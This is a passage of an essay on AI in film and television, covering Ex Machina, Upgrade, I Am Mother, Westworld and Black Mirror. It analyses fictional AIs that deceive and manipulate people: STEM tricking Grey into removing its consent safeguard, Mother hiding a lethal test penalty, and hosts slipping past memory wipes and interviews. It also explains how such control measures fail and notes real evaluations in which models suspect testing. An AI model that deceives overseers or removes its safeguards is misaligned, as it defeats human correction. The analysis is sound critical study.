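*Ex Machina* began with an argument between Garland and a friend who agreed with the physicist Roger Penrose that no machine could be conscious. Garland disliked the idea, read about AI to keep up, and found *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by the roboticist Murray Shanahan. Shanahan treats consciousness as something physical that science can keep investigating. Garland thought of the story while trying to follow this and similar arguments. He then approached Shanahan to "test the science", according to Imperial College London's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina"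 Sci-Fi film*.

Shanahan is modest about his role. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he recalls that the script was "95% done" when he first saw it, that he corrected a few small phrases, and that he may never officially have been an adviser. He and Garland had lunch and met several more times during filming. He told Colin Smith of Imperial that his main influence came earlier, through the book. He would like to think it shaped how Caleb gradually comes to treat Ava as conscious without reasoning his way to it, an idea Shanahan took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

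Another reader may have made the most important correction to the script. Garland told Scientific American that someone who checked it, whom he didn't name, pointed out that the machine in a Turing test should be hidden, so he wrote Nathan's reply about having gone beyond that. Shanahan remembers admiring the reply, and calls the new test the "Garland test".

Shanahan did object to one shot near the end, in which Ava looks around the house, alone, and smiles. He told Garland to take the smile out because it was too human, but Garland kept it. Shanahan supposes that Garland saw it as a sign that she is conscious as people are, because she has no one to put it on for. Caleb never gets evidence of this kind, because when he is with Ava, she has someone to persuade. The script also called for a shot of the world as Ava perceives it, full of waveforms and facial recognition vectors and "utterly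 alien". It was in an early cut but not in the finished film. Shanahan thinks it might have inclined viewers to believe that she is not conscious as people are.

Garland also let Shanahan fill a window on Caleb's computer screen with code, which Holmes reprints in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*. The program finds the prime numbers 9781, 1993, 2657 and 11, subtracts 1, 1, 2 and 2 respectively, and prints the results in a row. This gives 9780199226559, the ISBN of Shanahan's book.

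The documented influence therefore concerns consciousness. Filming started in July 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out, so Garland didn't take the treacherous turn from it. Yudkowsky and colleagues had described something similar in 2010, but neither Garland nor Shanahan mentions them in these interviews.

### STEM asks permission

At the end of *Upgrade*, a computer chip called STEM completes its plan to take over the body of Grey Trace (Logan Marshall-Green), a mechanic. Grey's mind is left in a dream where his wife is still alive.

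To have Grey's body to itself, STEM had to break his mind, and it did so by putting him through one killing after another. It first sent him to a hacker to remove the input guard, a safeguard that kept it from moving him without his consent. It also wanted its inventor, Eron Keen, dead because he could report it or build another STEM, and it wanted the killers Keen had hired dead because they could lead the police to Keen. Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* sets out these aims. STEM had controlled Keen for years and had ordered him to hire the killers. They murdered Grey's wife, Asha, so that he would hate them enough to hunt them, and shot him in the neck because he would accept a chip in his spine only if he couldn't walk.

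Grey agrees to much of this. At first STEM can control his limbs only with his permission. He gives it during a fight he is losing, and STEM kills the other man. He gives it again to get a name out of a second man, whom STEM tortures to death. STEM then warns him that Keen is shutting the chip down remotely and that a hacker can prevent it. This apparent self-defence ends STEM's need for permission, and when Grey wants to give up the hunt, he finds that he can't. The Birth.Movies.Death. review *UPGRADE Insists On Taking Tech Seriously* (2018) compares STEM to an abusive friend who uses the good times to cover the manipulation.

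The permission rule is a form of capability control, and it fails because STEM decides when to ask, and someone who may die within the minute will agree to almost anything. The rule also doesn't cover what STEM says to Grey or what it makes Keen do. Den of Geek couldn't explain why STEM didn't simply have Keen install it without the rule, or why Keen didn't break the chip on the operating table. These are real plot holes, though the rule does help STEM, because always asking gives the impression that it would accept a refusal.

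Whannell told Dent, in *Leigh Whannell on Upgrade*, that he couldn't get rid of the image of a paralysed man "being puppeteered by a computer", and that he then started reading Ray Kurzweil. He was less worried about AI than about people and "how much of ourselves we are giving to tech". Grey illustrates that worry, since he distrusts technology but still hands over his body a little at a time. Whannell wrote his first draft at least six years before making the film, so the basic story is older than the warnings of 2014.

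### The third child

In *I Am Mother*, a robot called Mother (voiced by Rose Byrne) brings up a girl, Daughter (Clara Rugaard), in a sealed bunker after the extinction of humanity. Mother tells her the world outside is contaminated. A wounded woman (Hilary Swank) gets in and says it isn't, and that robots like Mother hunt people. In a line quoted in TruStory FM's *I Am Mother*, Mother answers that she is "governed by different parameters" from the woman's attackers, and asks Daughter, "Have I ever done you harm?"

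In *I Am Mother*, the AI called Mother controls all the robots, including the ones that attack people, and she caused the human extinction. She had become convinced that people would destroy themselves unless somebody reformed them with strong ethical principles, so she killed them and began again from stored embryos.

Mother's kindness to Daughter proves little about her motives. In *I AM MOTHER*, an early draft of the script by Michael Lloyd Green (2016), the small girl lies frightened in a vast dormitory of empty bunks. Mother moves the girl's bed to a room near her own docking station and lays "a cold hand" on her cheek. A robot that simply loved the child would do this, but so would one that needed her healthy and trusting for a project she knew nothing about.

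Daughter spends years studying difficult moral problems for an exam that includes psychological tests. She passes, and Mother lets her choose an embryo to be her brother. Then Daughter discovers that she is Mother's third child, and that Mother killed the second for failing. Mother keeps this penalty secret from the children. If they knew about it, the exam would be nearly worthless, because a child who expects to die for a wrong answer will give the right one whatever she believes. Mother also watches how Daughter treats the wounded woman, and later says she let the woman live only because it served her purpose.

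People who test real AI models also want them to behave as they would outside a test. Evaluations from 2026 report that leading models often suspect they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

The case for excusing what Mother did rests entirely on her forecast that people were about to wipe themselves out, and she killed everyone who might have checked it. If the forecast was right, she replaced an extinction with a fresh start, and she had to hide the plan because nobody would have agreed to it. But an AI with a mistaken forecast would have felt just as justified. A machine able to kill nearly everyone could presumably have taken away their weapons instead. Someone who deceives a child for her own good can at least hope that the child will approve as an adult. Daughter learns the truth, asks to raise the embryos without Mother, and shoots the robot's body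 once Mother agrees. She still carries on with the work Mother trained her for, so the plan may have succeeded. Mother's principles are harder to make sense of, because she killed children for poor exam results but would surely fail a pupil who proposed doing so.

### What they could have noticed

Caleb, Grey and Daughter all had evidence before they learned the truth. Most of it also had an innocent explanation.

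| What they could see | Innocent explanation | Explanation if there is a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ava starts talking about books the moment the cameras come back on | She is afraid of Nathan | She can act a part whenever she needs to |
| Ava reads Caleb's face and catches his lies | She is curious about people | She can tell what works on him |
| The killers shoot Asha dead but only paralyse Grey | They were careless | Somebody wanted him alive and unable to walk |
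| STEM kills a man who is no longer a threat | It is carrying out Grey's revenge | It is getting rid of a witness |
| Mother has never harmed Daughter | She is a good mother | She still needs her |

The characters' better clues were things the machine hadn't chosen to show them. Caleb finds Nathan's recordings of the earlier robots, which confirm that Ava has every reason to want to escape, and therefore to charm anyone who might help her. Grey's self-driving car malfunctions just before the killers attack. Much later, STEM makes another automated car crash into the detective following them, and Grey might have wondered then about the first crash.

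*I Am Mother* opens one day after the extinction, as the Christian Research Institute's *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix’s I Am Mother* notes, and Mother soon has a baby to look after. Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* points out that the next caption gives the time as 13,867 days. That is about 38 years, so Daughter, a teenager, can't be that baby. Daughter doesn't see the captions, but she finds a live mouse in the bunker, which Mother promptly incinerates, according to The Spool. If the mouse got in from outside, that would suggest the air outside isn't deadly.

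Of the three, only Daughter looks for evidence of this kind. She checks the woman's story against the wound, finds that the shot didn't come from the woman's own gun, and then finds traces of the children who came before her.

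## Behavioural code, updates and social prediction in Westworld

In HBO's series *Westworld* (2016 to 2022), a company called Delos runs a theme park in the 2050s where rich guests play at being cowboys among lifelike robots called hosts. Many of the guests come to rape and kill the hosts. Delos hides the truth from the hosts, who believe they are people living in the Old West. When a host dies, technicians repair its body, clear its memory and send it back to work.

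Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy based the series on Michael Crichton's 1973 film about a similar park. According to Semafor, the producer J. J. Abrams suggested telling the story more from the robots' point of view. By the third season, Nolan and Joy had moved the story outside the park, where a machine manages people much as Delos manages hosts.

### How Delos controls a host

Dolores Abernathy (Evan Rachel Wood), a rancher's daughter, wakes up, greets her father on the porch, rides into town and drops a can of food in the street. Whoever picks it up, whether a guest or a gunslinger host called Teddy, starts the next part of her story. The next morning she repeats this script, which is called her loop. She can improvise conversation with any guest who stops her, but Delos's writers have decided where she goes and what she wants.

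Technicians can adjust a host's character on a tablet, which has scales for traits such as loyalty and sensitivity to pain. They also use spoken commands. In the first episode, as Westworld Wiki's *The Original* recounts, technicians tell Dolores to drop her accent and stop showing emotion, and another host freezes with a glass halfway to his mouth. They clear each host's memory between stories, so Dolores doesn't recognise a guest who has been coming to the park for thirty years.

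Hosts may kill each other but cannot harm guests. When Teddy tries to teach Dolores to shoot, she cannot pull the trigger. The park's guns also protect guests, since a bullet that kills a host leaves a guest unhurt.

Most of these measures are capability control, but the loyalty scale is motivation selection, and the ban on harm is a fixed rule like the Pilgrims' in *Automata*. Delos's barriers are not independent, so having many of them is less reassuring than it looks. Four independent barriers that each failed on one day in a hundred would all fail together on one day in 100 million. At Delos, however, a failed memory wipe also weakens several of the other barriers. A host who remembers yesterday can recognise that it is living in a loop, notice what the technicians' commands do, and work out which people never die.

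Delos checks its hosts by interviewing them. Dolores tells the staff that she has never questioned the nature of her reality, has never lied and would never hurt a living thing, and they send her home. The next morning she slaps and kills a fly on her neck. Perhaps the ban on hurting living things never covered insects, but then her answer was wrong and nobody noticed. The staff could easily have tested her answer, because a fly had walked across her open eye at an earlier interview.

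### Deleted but not overwritten

Robert Ford (Anthony Hopkins), the park's co-founder, adds tiny, absent-minded gestures he calls "reveries" to a routine software update. Bernard Lowe (Jeffrey Wright), the head programmer, admires them because he thinks such details make guests fall in love with the hosts.

To make the gestures lifelike, Ford's update draws on the host's past experiences. Delos technicians have been purging such memories from hosts for decades, but nothing has yet overwritten the ones the update uses. Many ordinary computers delete files in the same way. They remove the file's entry from an index and mark its space as free, but the contents stay on the disk until the computer needs the room, and recovery software can often read them.

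Delos sensibly gives the update to only about 200 hosts at first, a tenth of the total. One of them, the sheriff, seizes up in front of two guests. Theresa Cullen, the head of quality assurance, wants to withdraw the update at once because there are 1,400 guests in the park. The head writer protests that losing 200 hosts would ruin his stories, and she agrees to wait for a diagnosis. That night a bandit called Walter abandons his script and shoots up a saloon full of other hosts. Cullen then recalls every updated host, and the writer stages a bloody robbery a week early so that the guests won't wonder where the hosts have gone.

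Dolores's father, Peter, has meanwhile found a guest's photograph of the modern world and cannot stop thinking about it. Hosts play several characters over the years. Refinery29's *Westworld Episode 6 Recap* (2016) calls each one a "build". Peter once played a cultist and cannibal who quoted Shakespeare. When Ford questions him, he switches between fear for his daughter and the cultist's threats, then grabs Ford. The staff put Peter and Walter into storage and send the others, including Dolores, back to work.

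Each part of this system had looked safe for a reason that the update removed:

| Part | Why it looked safe | What the reveries changed |
|---|---|---|
| New gestures | A host who brushes her lip hurts nobody | The gestures retrieve old memories |
| Purged memories | No program used them | The gestures do |
| Old characters | The host now plays somebody else | Words and aims from the old part come back |
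| Violent stories | The victim forgets them | The victim has a reason to fear guests |
| Interviews | A host with no past has little to hide | The host may know more than it tells |

Testing the gestures on a newly built host would have revealed no fault, because a new host has no purged memories. Testing every combination of parts is rarely practical. Ten parts need only ten tests if tested separately, but they form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testers therefore have to guess which combinations matter, and nobody at Delos would have included memories that no program used among the parts to test. Overwriting the memories properly would have been simpler, since no later update could then have reached them.

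Ford knew what reveries could do, though, so this was not entirely an accident. According to the Westworld Wiki, his late partner, Arnold, had written an earlier version before the park opened, which helped Dolores solve the "maze", Arnold's test of empathy and imagination. Arnold then tried to stop the opening by merging a killer's personality into Dolores and having her destroy the other hosts and shoot him.

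Cullen's staff are therefore treating a deliberate change by Ford, the park's director, as a bug. Their diagnostics might catch a programmer's mistake, but they aren't designed to catch a director who is deceiving them. Bernard suspects Ford's unofficial addition but doesn't tell Cullen. He later learns that he is a host, built by Ford and obedient to him, so Ford controls the person who is supposed to check his work.

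At the end of the first season, Ford leaves Dolores the old gun that killed Arnold and can harm people. She shoots Ford in front of his guests and then fires on them. The writers present memory as a step towards consciousness and consciousness as the reason for the revolt, but the sheriff broke down without showing any sign of consciousness.

### Maeve turns up her intelligence

Maeve Millay (Thandiwe Newton), the madam of the local brothel, learns to wake herself in the repair laboratory. She persuades one technician, Felix, to help her, threatens another, Sylvester, with a scalpel, and then has them edit her settings on the tablet. Cranmer, reviewing the episode for Criminal Element, describes her ordering them to lower her loyalty and her sensitivity to pain and to raise her "bulk apperception", roughly her general intelligence, to the maximum. She later learns to control other hosts with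 her voice.

This resembles the self-improvement that Good and Omohundro expected, except that Maeve designs nothing and only raises a setting to a maximum that Delos's engineers had already provided. A machine with unused capacity like this can suddenly become much more intelligent, but only once, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each version to design the next. Delos could have prevented this by not building hosts so much more capable than their jobs required, or by requiring someone outside the room to approve the change. As with Baymax's access port, anyone who could frighten one technician could change the machine's values.

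While working on Maeve, the technicians see that someone has already altered her. Jezebel's *How Would You Modify Your Own Westworld Host Personality?* notes that this person had changed her paranoia and self-preservation. A host with more of both would want to escape, so Maeve may be right that she chose to leave, even if someone else made her want to.

In the season finale, Bernard shows Maeve that her escape is part of her program. Whoever wrote it had logged in under the name "Arnold". Fetchland describes Bernard pointing to the plan on the screen and Maeve refusing to believe it. Her indignation doesn't prove whether she chose to escape, because a programmer could have written that reaction too, and a scripted decision might feel to her exactly like a free one.

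Maeve's behaviour is slightly better evidence. She boards the train that will take her out of the park, sees a mother with a daughter, and gets off to look for the host who once played her own child. If she was programmed to escape, getting off the train departs from the program. But Bernard has shown her only part of the plan, and whoever wrote it knew about her daughter, so she can't rule out that her return was scripted too.

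Maeve had earlier asked Bernard to delete her memories of the girl. He said he couldn't without damaging her mind, and that she needs her memories to learn from mistakes. Delos had been wiping hosts for decades without this problem, but Maeve's mind now seems to have developed around what she remembers. If so, memory wipes work as a safeguard only until the machine starts to depend on its past, which may be when the operators need them most.

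### Caleb's file

The third season, broadcast from March to May 2020, introduces Rehoboam, a giant computer owned by the company Incite. Rehoboam predicts the lives of everyone on Earth. Its designers, Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel) and his brother, saw a nuclear explosion destroy Paris when they were children and wanted to prevent anything similar. Incite's founder, Liam Dempsey, supplied the data and hoped to make money from the forecasts. Nolan has said that the idea came from John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), in which a corporation's computer, also named after an ancient king, has power over people's lives.

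Incite collected most of its data before privacy laws existed. According to CBR, its records on Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul), a former soldier who works in construction, include what he wore, said and vomited as a child on the day his mother abandoned him in a diner. Rehoboam uses such details to predict the most likely course of each life. It also seems to flag departures from the forecast for its own use, with captions such as "Divergences" and "Elevated Scrutiny", which are quoted in Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*.

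Rehoboam controls people mostly by denying them things. Employers consult it, and it approves a job or promotion only if the decision fits its plan for the future. It predicts that Caleb will kill himself in ten to twelve years, so nobody offers him better work. His file also contains the line "Marriage Not Recommended, Children Not Allowed", which CBR quotes. Caleb doesn't know the forecast exists, so he can't tell why his applications fail, and he can't correct the forecast or appeal against it.

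Dolores, who has escaped from the park, shows him the file. In a speech quoted in /Film's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*, she says that no one will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, "but by not investing, they ensure the outcome". She is right that the forecast makes the outcome more likely, but it doesn't ensure it, since a man with a dull job may still live a long life.

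### A forecast that makes itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that helps make itself true. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because people hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Unlike a prediction about an eclipse, a prediction about a person can have this effect if somebody with power over that person acts on it.

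Suppose a computer picks out 1,000 people as likely to fail at a certain job. If they were all hired, 600 would fail and end up poor, and 400 would do well. Employers instead bar all of them, and ten years later 800 are poor. The computer now appears to have been right about 800 people, compared with 600 if everyone had been hired. Yet the ban made at least 200 people poor who would otherwise have done well, and as many as 400 if it also pushed 200 of the others into something that suited them better.

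The error grows if programmers train the computer on its own record. The computer will then put the risk for similar people at 80 per cent instead of 60. An employer who accepts a risk of up to 70 per cent might have hired them before, but now turns them away. The new data cannot correct the mistake, because nobody in the group gets the job.

One remedy is to hire some of them anyway. If employers chose 100 of the 1,000 at random, about 60 would fail, which would show that the ban was responsible for the difference. The test would leave the employers with about 60 bad appointments, so they would probably rather trust the record.

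Another problem arises if the computer's owners judge it by how often it is right. Suppose that good training would reduce the number of failures to 300:

| What happens to the 1,000 people | Number who end up poor | How often "will fail" proves right |
|---|---|---|
| Employers hire them all | 600 | 60% |
| Employers bar them all | 800 | 80% |
| Employers hire and train them all | 300 | 30% |

The training does the most good, but it makes the computer look useless. If a computer could influence how people were treated and its only goal was to make accurate predictions, it would recommend the ban. That goal is misspecified, because its owners wanted to predict failures in order to reduce them. The Machine in *Person of Interest* has the reverse problem. Whenever Reese saves a victim, the murder the Machine predicted doesn't happen, so someone who only counted murders would conclude that it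 was often wrong.

Not every refusal based on a forecast does this kind of harm. A bank that turns down a borrower who would have defaulted anyway hasn't caused the default. The harm comes from the difference between what happens after people act on the prediction and what would have happened otherwise, and Rehoboam's files don't record the latter.

*Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) shows a cruder form of social prediction in Project Insight. Hydra, a fascist organisation hidden inside an intelligence agency, uses an algorithm to predict who might threaten it from people's bank records, emails and exam results. Hydra plans to shoot them all from flying warships. Nobody could check the predictions, because the people would be dead before they had done anything. In *Westworld*, Incite would at least have a record of what became of Caleb, however misleading.

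### The people Rehoboam cannot predict

Serac calls people whose behaviour Rehoboam repeatedly fails to predict "outliers", and regards them as a danger to everybody else. He treats his computer's failure to predict them as a fault in them, but a person can be hard to predict without being dangerous. A man who gives away his savings on impulse might be an outlier too.

Removing outliers also makes Rehoboam look more accurate. If it predicts 950 out of 1,000 people correctly and Serac locks up the other 50, it will be right about everyone who is left, even though its method hasn't improved.

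Serac first locks up his own brother, who helped to design the computer, and tries to "edit" him, as The A.V. Club puts it. He sends other outliers to war, which he calls a "wood-chipper", as quoted by Kotaku Australia. Outliers he can recondition return to society with false memories, and he freezes those he can't. Caleb is one of the reconditioned. He had worked for the system, catching other outliers through a phone app that offers criminal jobs, and had killed his friend Francis, whom he remembers as a casualty of war. According to The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld*, people are just another kind of host to Serac. Like a host, Caleb has a loop, a fixed place in someone else's story and a past that technicians have rewritten.

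Dempsey discovers too late that the forecasts have gaps. Before he confronts Serac about the prisoners, he checks Rehoboam's forecast, which says Serac won't hurt him. Serac tells him about a "bubble of agency", a brief moment when a person can do something the computer didn't predict, and beats him to death. Dempsey would have been safer without the forecast, because he might have brought a bodyguard.

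Serac's defence is that people left to themselves destroyed Paris and would have destroyed everything else. If he is right, ruining a few thousand lives might be justified, but his evidence consists mainly of Rehoboam's own forecasts, and he has locked up the people most likely to prove them wrong. Dolores eventually sends everyone in the world their own file, and riots break out. Serac could take the riots as proof that people need managing, but they could equally result from people learning all at once about years of secret control. Dolores's plan is also flawed, because telling a desperate person that a computer predicts their death may help make the forecast true.

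Nolan was already worried about this kind of machine two years before Rehoboam appeared. According to The Verge's *Westworld creator on the future of AI*, he said at a video games fair in June 2018 that algorithms were driving more and more of people's lives and that the data behind them had no conscience. He found "artificial stupidity" more frightening than artificial intelligence and said that "we'll be lucky if the future looks like Westworld". Ornelas's *Science vs. Fiction* (2024) reports that he told an audience at Sundance much the same, saying that he wasn't afraid of "Evan Rachel Wood as a robot".

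### An evening with Sam Altman

Nolan had met people from AI companies while making *Person of Interest*, and *Westworld* brought him closer to them. In the Wired interview of February 2026, he told Drummond about the first time he and Joy showed the pilot to a large group. HBO wanted to look like a technology company at the time, partly to attract a buyer, and its chief executive, Richard Plepler, arranged a screening at the investor Yuri Milner's enormous house in Mountain View. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was master of ceremonies and had brought people from the company.

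Semafor had given a different account in 2025, reporting that Nolan held "the premiere" in San Francisco for an audience of Silicon Valley notables that included Altman. Mountain View is some distance south of San Francisco, and the official premiere was in Hollywood on 28 September 2016, as the photographs published by TheWrap (2016) show. Semafor may have been describing the same evening and using "premiere" loosely, or there may have been two events. Wired's version is probably the better guide to the evening at Milner's house, because it is more detailed and in Nolan's own words. In both versions Altman attended an early screening, but neither suggests that he influenced the scripts.

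Nolan does credit one idea in the series to an AI laboratory. He told Drummond that he used to hear stories about DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. He said DeepMind had criteria for when to end an experiment, "and that went straight into Westworld". The dates fit, since HBO ordered the pilot in August 2013 and Nolan filmed it a year later. But he didn't say what the criteria were or which scenes they had inspired. The closest match in the first season may be Ford's habit of resetting hosts that show signs of consciousness. Nolan's recollection is the only evidence for the story, though he had little reason to invent it and is known to have talked to two of DeepMind's founders.

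Nolan's claim that the series has influenced AI research is harder to assess. In 2025 he told Semafor that he had spoken directly to people in AI "who are basing some of their ideas on the reveries", and that he didn't know whether to feel alarmed or flattered. Semafor's article went further, stating that some AI laboratories had based new techniques on the reveries, and its headline said that *Westworld* was helping to build AI. In the accompanying newsletter, Albergotti (2025) described researchers as "using fictional techniques" from the series. Nolan had spoken only of ideas and named no researcher or laboratory, and neither Semafor piece quotes one who confirms the story.

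The claim is still plausible in a weak form. By 2025 AI companies were working on systems that remember earlier conversations, and an engineer who had watched *Westworld* might well have thought of the reveries. But developers had reason enough to add memory without the show, because an assistant that forgets a customer's name between conversations is less useful. Showing that a real technique came from the series would require stronger evidence, such as a design document that mentions it or a researcher who remembers taking the idea from there.

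## Digital copies and autonomous machines in Black Mirror

Charlie Brooker's *Black Mirror* began on Britain's Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Each episode tells a separate story, and seven of those released between 2013 and 2017 deal with copies of people or with machines that kill. Much of the suffering in the series happens out of sight, in a plastic egg, a toy monkey and a computer game, whereas the hosts in *Westworld* suffer visibly in lifelike bodies.

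The series depicts three things that are easy to confuse. An imitation is a program that has learned to talk like a particular person from that person's messages and recordings. A digital copy, or upload, such as Will Caster in *Transcendence*, is a running computer model of a person's mind, and in these stories it is conscious. An autonomous hunter is a machine that tracks and kills people without feeling anything.

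| Episode | Machine or copy | Can it suffer, in the story? |
|---|---|---|
| "Be Right Back" (2013) | An imitation of a dead man | Probably not |
| "White Christmas" (2014) | Copies of a rich woman and a murder suspect | Yes |
| "San Junipero" (2016) | Minds of the dying and dead in a seaside town | Yes, but many are happy |
| "Hated in the Nation" (2016) | Robot bees | No |
| "USS Callister" (2017) | Copies of a programmer's colleagues in his private game | Yes |
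| "Metalhead" (2017) | Robot dogs | No |
| "Black Museum" (2017) | Copies in a toy and in a museum exhibit | Yes |

### An imitation of Ash

In "Be Right Back", Martha's partner Ash dies in a road accident. A friend signs her up, without asking, for a service that writes to her in his style. She gives it his emails and videos, it starts to phone her in his voice, and eventually she orders a synthetic body for it. It makes Ash's jokes but does whatever she tells it, and she misses being argued with. Years later she keeps it in the attic. The program had only what Ash showed to other people to learn from, so it is worst at imitating what he did in private, including how he quarrelled with Martha.

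The harm in the episode falls mainly on the living. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) cites the episode as fiction that has "rapidly transitioned into real possibilities", but doesn't claim that any developer got the idea from it. Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot in 2016 from the text messages of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko. In 2021 newspapers reported that Joshua Barbeau had talked to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. In 2025 an Arizona court watched a video avatar of a murdered man, Chris Pelkey, address his killer.

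Spitale and Germani want both the dead person and the user to have agreed to such a program, but Ash never did. They also report that there is little evidence on whether these programs ease grief or prolong it. An outcome like Martha's, with the copy kept in the attic, is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how common it would be. *Remember You* (2026) raises the further problem that a program's apparent personality may change as the user keeps talking to it. If a widow often corrects the program, it may come to resemble the husband she would have preferred instead of the one who died.

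*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) distinguishes "reincarnation" from "representation". Roughly, a reincarnation program speaks as the dead person, while a representation program presents their life without pretending to be them. Martha's service offers only reincarnation. Spitale and Germani worry that some users will come to believe that the program contains a dead person's consciousness, mistaking an imitation for a digital copy.

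### How Matt breaks Greta's copy

The copies in "White Christmas" are called cookies. Greta (Oona Chaplin) has a small device implanted in her head for a week while it learns how her mind works. Technicians then move it to a white, egg-shaped gadget, where a copy of her wakes up believing she is Greta. The copy's job is to run the real Greta's house, including the heating and the toast.

Designers of AI assistants struggle to make them understand what a user wants. The copy already knows exactly how Greta likes her toast, but she doesn't want to make it for someone else forever. When she refuses, Matt Trent (Jon Hamm), who trains cookies for a living, changes the speed at which she experiences time so that she spends three weeks alone in an empty white room. When she still refuses, he makes her spend six months there. She can't sleep and has nothing to do, and by the end she is begging for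 work.

The treatment works because Matt doesn't have to wait with Greta's copy. A kidnapper who locks someone up for six months must bring food the whole time and hope that nobody calls, while Matt waits only a few seconds. He can also repeat the treatment as often as he likes, and the copy has no body to wear out and cannot die.

The police use the same method on Joe Potter (Rafe Spall), who has killed his former fiancée's father. A copy of Joe spends what seems like five years in a snowbound cabin with Matt and confesses, which is enough to convict the real Joe. An officer then sets the copy's clock to 1,000 years a minute and leaves a Christmas song playing.

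At 1,000 years per minute, the copy lives through 1.44 million years for every day the officer leaves it running, nearly five times as long as our species has existed. The 8 billion people on Earth together live through about 22 million years in a day, so sixteen copies running at this speed would experience more time than all of them combined.

### The argument for a catastrophe

Many people who watch this scene feel that something monstrous has happened. The argument that they are right, and that it could happen on a huge scale, has four premises:

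1. A digital copy of a mind can be conscious, and so can suffer.
2. Suffering matters wherever it occurs, in a computer as much as in a skull.
3. Copies are cheap to make and can run fast.
4. Somebody will make them suffer, or let them.

The usual argument for the first premise is that a mind depends on what brain cells do, not on what they are made of, so a computer that did the same would have the same experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, most participants thought that conscious computers were possible in principle. Some thought it parochial to suppose that only living tissue could be conscious, while sceptics pointed to theories on which consciousness requires biology. A critic might add that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. However, a computer that simulates adding numbers does add them, and the dispute is over whether simulating pain would likewise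 produce pain or only represent it, as with the storm.

*Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) makes the more unusual objection that copying a conscious state would contradict special relativity. If that is right, no program can be conscious, since anyone can copy a program. One reply is that two identical states would belong to two people, who would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences.

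"White Christmas" can't help settle whether a digital copy would be conscious. Viewers accept that Greta's copy is conscious because Oona Chaplin plays her, but the copy would look just as desperate if the device were only producing the words and gestures of despair.

The second premise is harder to deny, but Greta's copy raises a puzzle about consent. The copy remembers agreeing to the operation, and if she inherits Greta's decisions along with her memories, perhaps she has agreed to the job. But Greta expected to go home afterwards, and nobody can consent to slavery on another person's behalf. The same puzzle arises with Joe's copy. The police treat it as Joe when they want somebody to punish, and as equipment when they leave it switched on over Christmas. But the copy should have Joe's legal rights if it is Joe, and it hasn't killed anyone if it is not.

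The third premise is weakest at the speeds Brooker chose. A thousand years a minute is about 526 million times normal speed. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so an equally efficient computer would need about 10.5 billion watts to run Joe that fast, the output of about ten nuclear reactors. Even six months in five seconds would take some 63 million watts, far more than a kitchen device could draw. Computers may become far more efficient than brains, but the cruelty would be possible even if they don't. At a hundred times normal speed, the copy would need 2,000 watts, about as much as a kettle, and would get through six months in under two days.

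A mind with a finite memory would also forget most of 1.44 million years. Forgetting would make Joe's sentence stranger but not much kinder, because a person with amnesia still feels pain.

In "San Junipero", two women, Kelly and Yorkie, fall in love in a simulated 1980s beach town, which elderly people can visit and where the dead can live on as copies. They decide to stay. The copies there are as easy to make and as conscious as the copy of Greta in "White Christmas", but the residents chose to come and can leave for good whenever they want. Copying minds might produce an enormous amount of happiness, depending on who controls how fast time passes for the copies and whether they can leave.

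### Greta among the researchers

Max Daniel, who worked on preventing extreme suffering at the Foundational Research Institute, used Greta's story to support something like the fourth premise. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk given in Boston, opened with the story and screenshots of Matt and the egg before revealing that they came from television. Daniel defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

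Daniel said the story was "virtually certain" not to happen in that form. He also said it "wasn't an s-risk", because it involved too few victims. He used it to illustrate the importance of artificial sentience and "severe suffering caused by an agent without evil intent". Matt makes Greta's copy suffer because that is the quickest way to get her to make toast, not because he wants her to suffer. Daniel compared this to factory farming, which also causes suffering that nobody wants for its own sake.

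The comparison fits Matt well, but it fits the rest of the series less well. The officer who speeds up Joe's clock means to punish him. In "USS Callister", the programmer Robert Daly (Jesse Plemons) makes copies of colleagues who have annoyed him and bullies them in his private game. (He makes them from stolen DNA, which is a plot hole, because DNA doesn't contain memories.) In "Black Museum", visitors pay to electrocute a copy of a condemned man and take home a souvenir in which another copy of him is in agony forever. Daniel thought that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the danger, but Brooker evidently expects more people to act on it.

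Daniel also worried about conscious machines that are "voiceless" and might suffer without anyone noticing. In "Black Museum", released later that year, a husband lets a salesman put the mind of his comatose wife, Carrie, into a toy monkey, which can say only that it loves you and needs a hug. The salesman explains that the law now requires such a device to be able to express at least five emotions. That would make it easier for Carrie to complain, but it wouldn't change her situation.

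Objectors often find such risks too improbable to take seriously. But if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Joe's copy was conscious, leaving it on for a day would still cause 14,400 years of suffering on average. This reasoning can make almost any fantasy seem urgent if the numbers are big enough. Daniel denied making that mistake, arguing that the possibility of conscious machines follows from most current theories of mind and isn't an arbitrary guess. This is a fair answer if the chance is 1 per cent, but a poor one if it is one in a billion.

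*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses Greta in a similar way. It recommends the cookie scene as an example of enslavement and says such depictions "can vividly illustrate the severity of AI suffering". It also warns that the suffering of a real AI "may not look like how we expect it to". The scene may be misleading in that respect, since Greta's copy has a human face and screams.

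### The bees and their off switch

In "Hated in the Nation", bees are nearly extinct, and a company called Granular has replaced them with tiny robots. The robots can recognise faces because the government helped pay for them on condition that it could use them for surveillance. Garrett Scholes, a former Granular employee, takes control of them and uses them to kill whoever the public names most often online each day with the hashtag #DeathTo.

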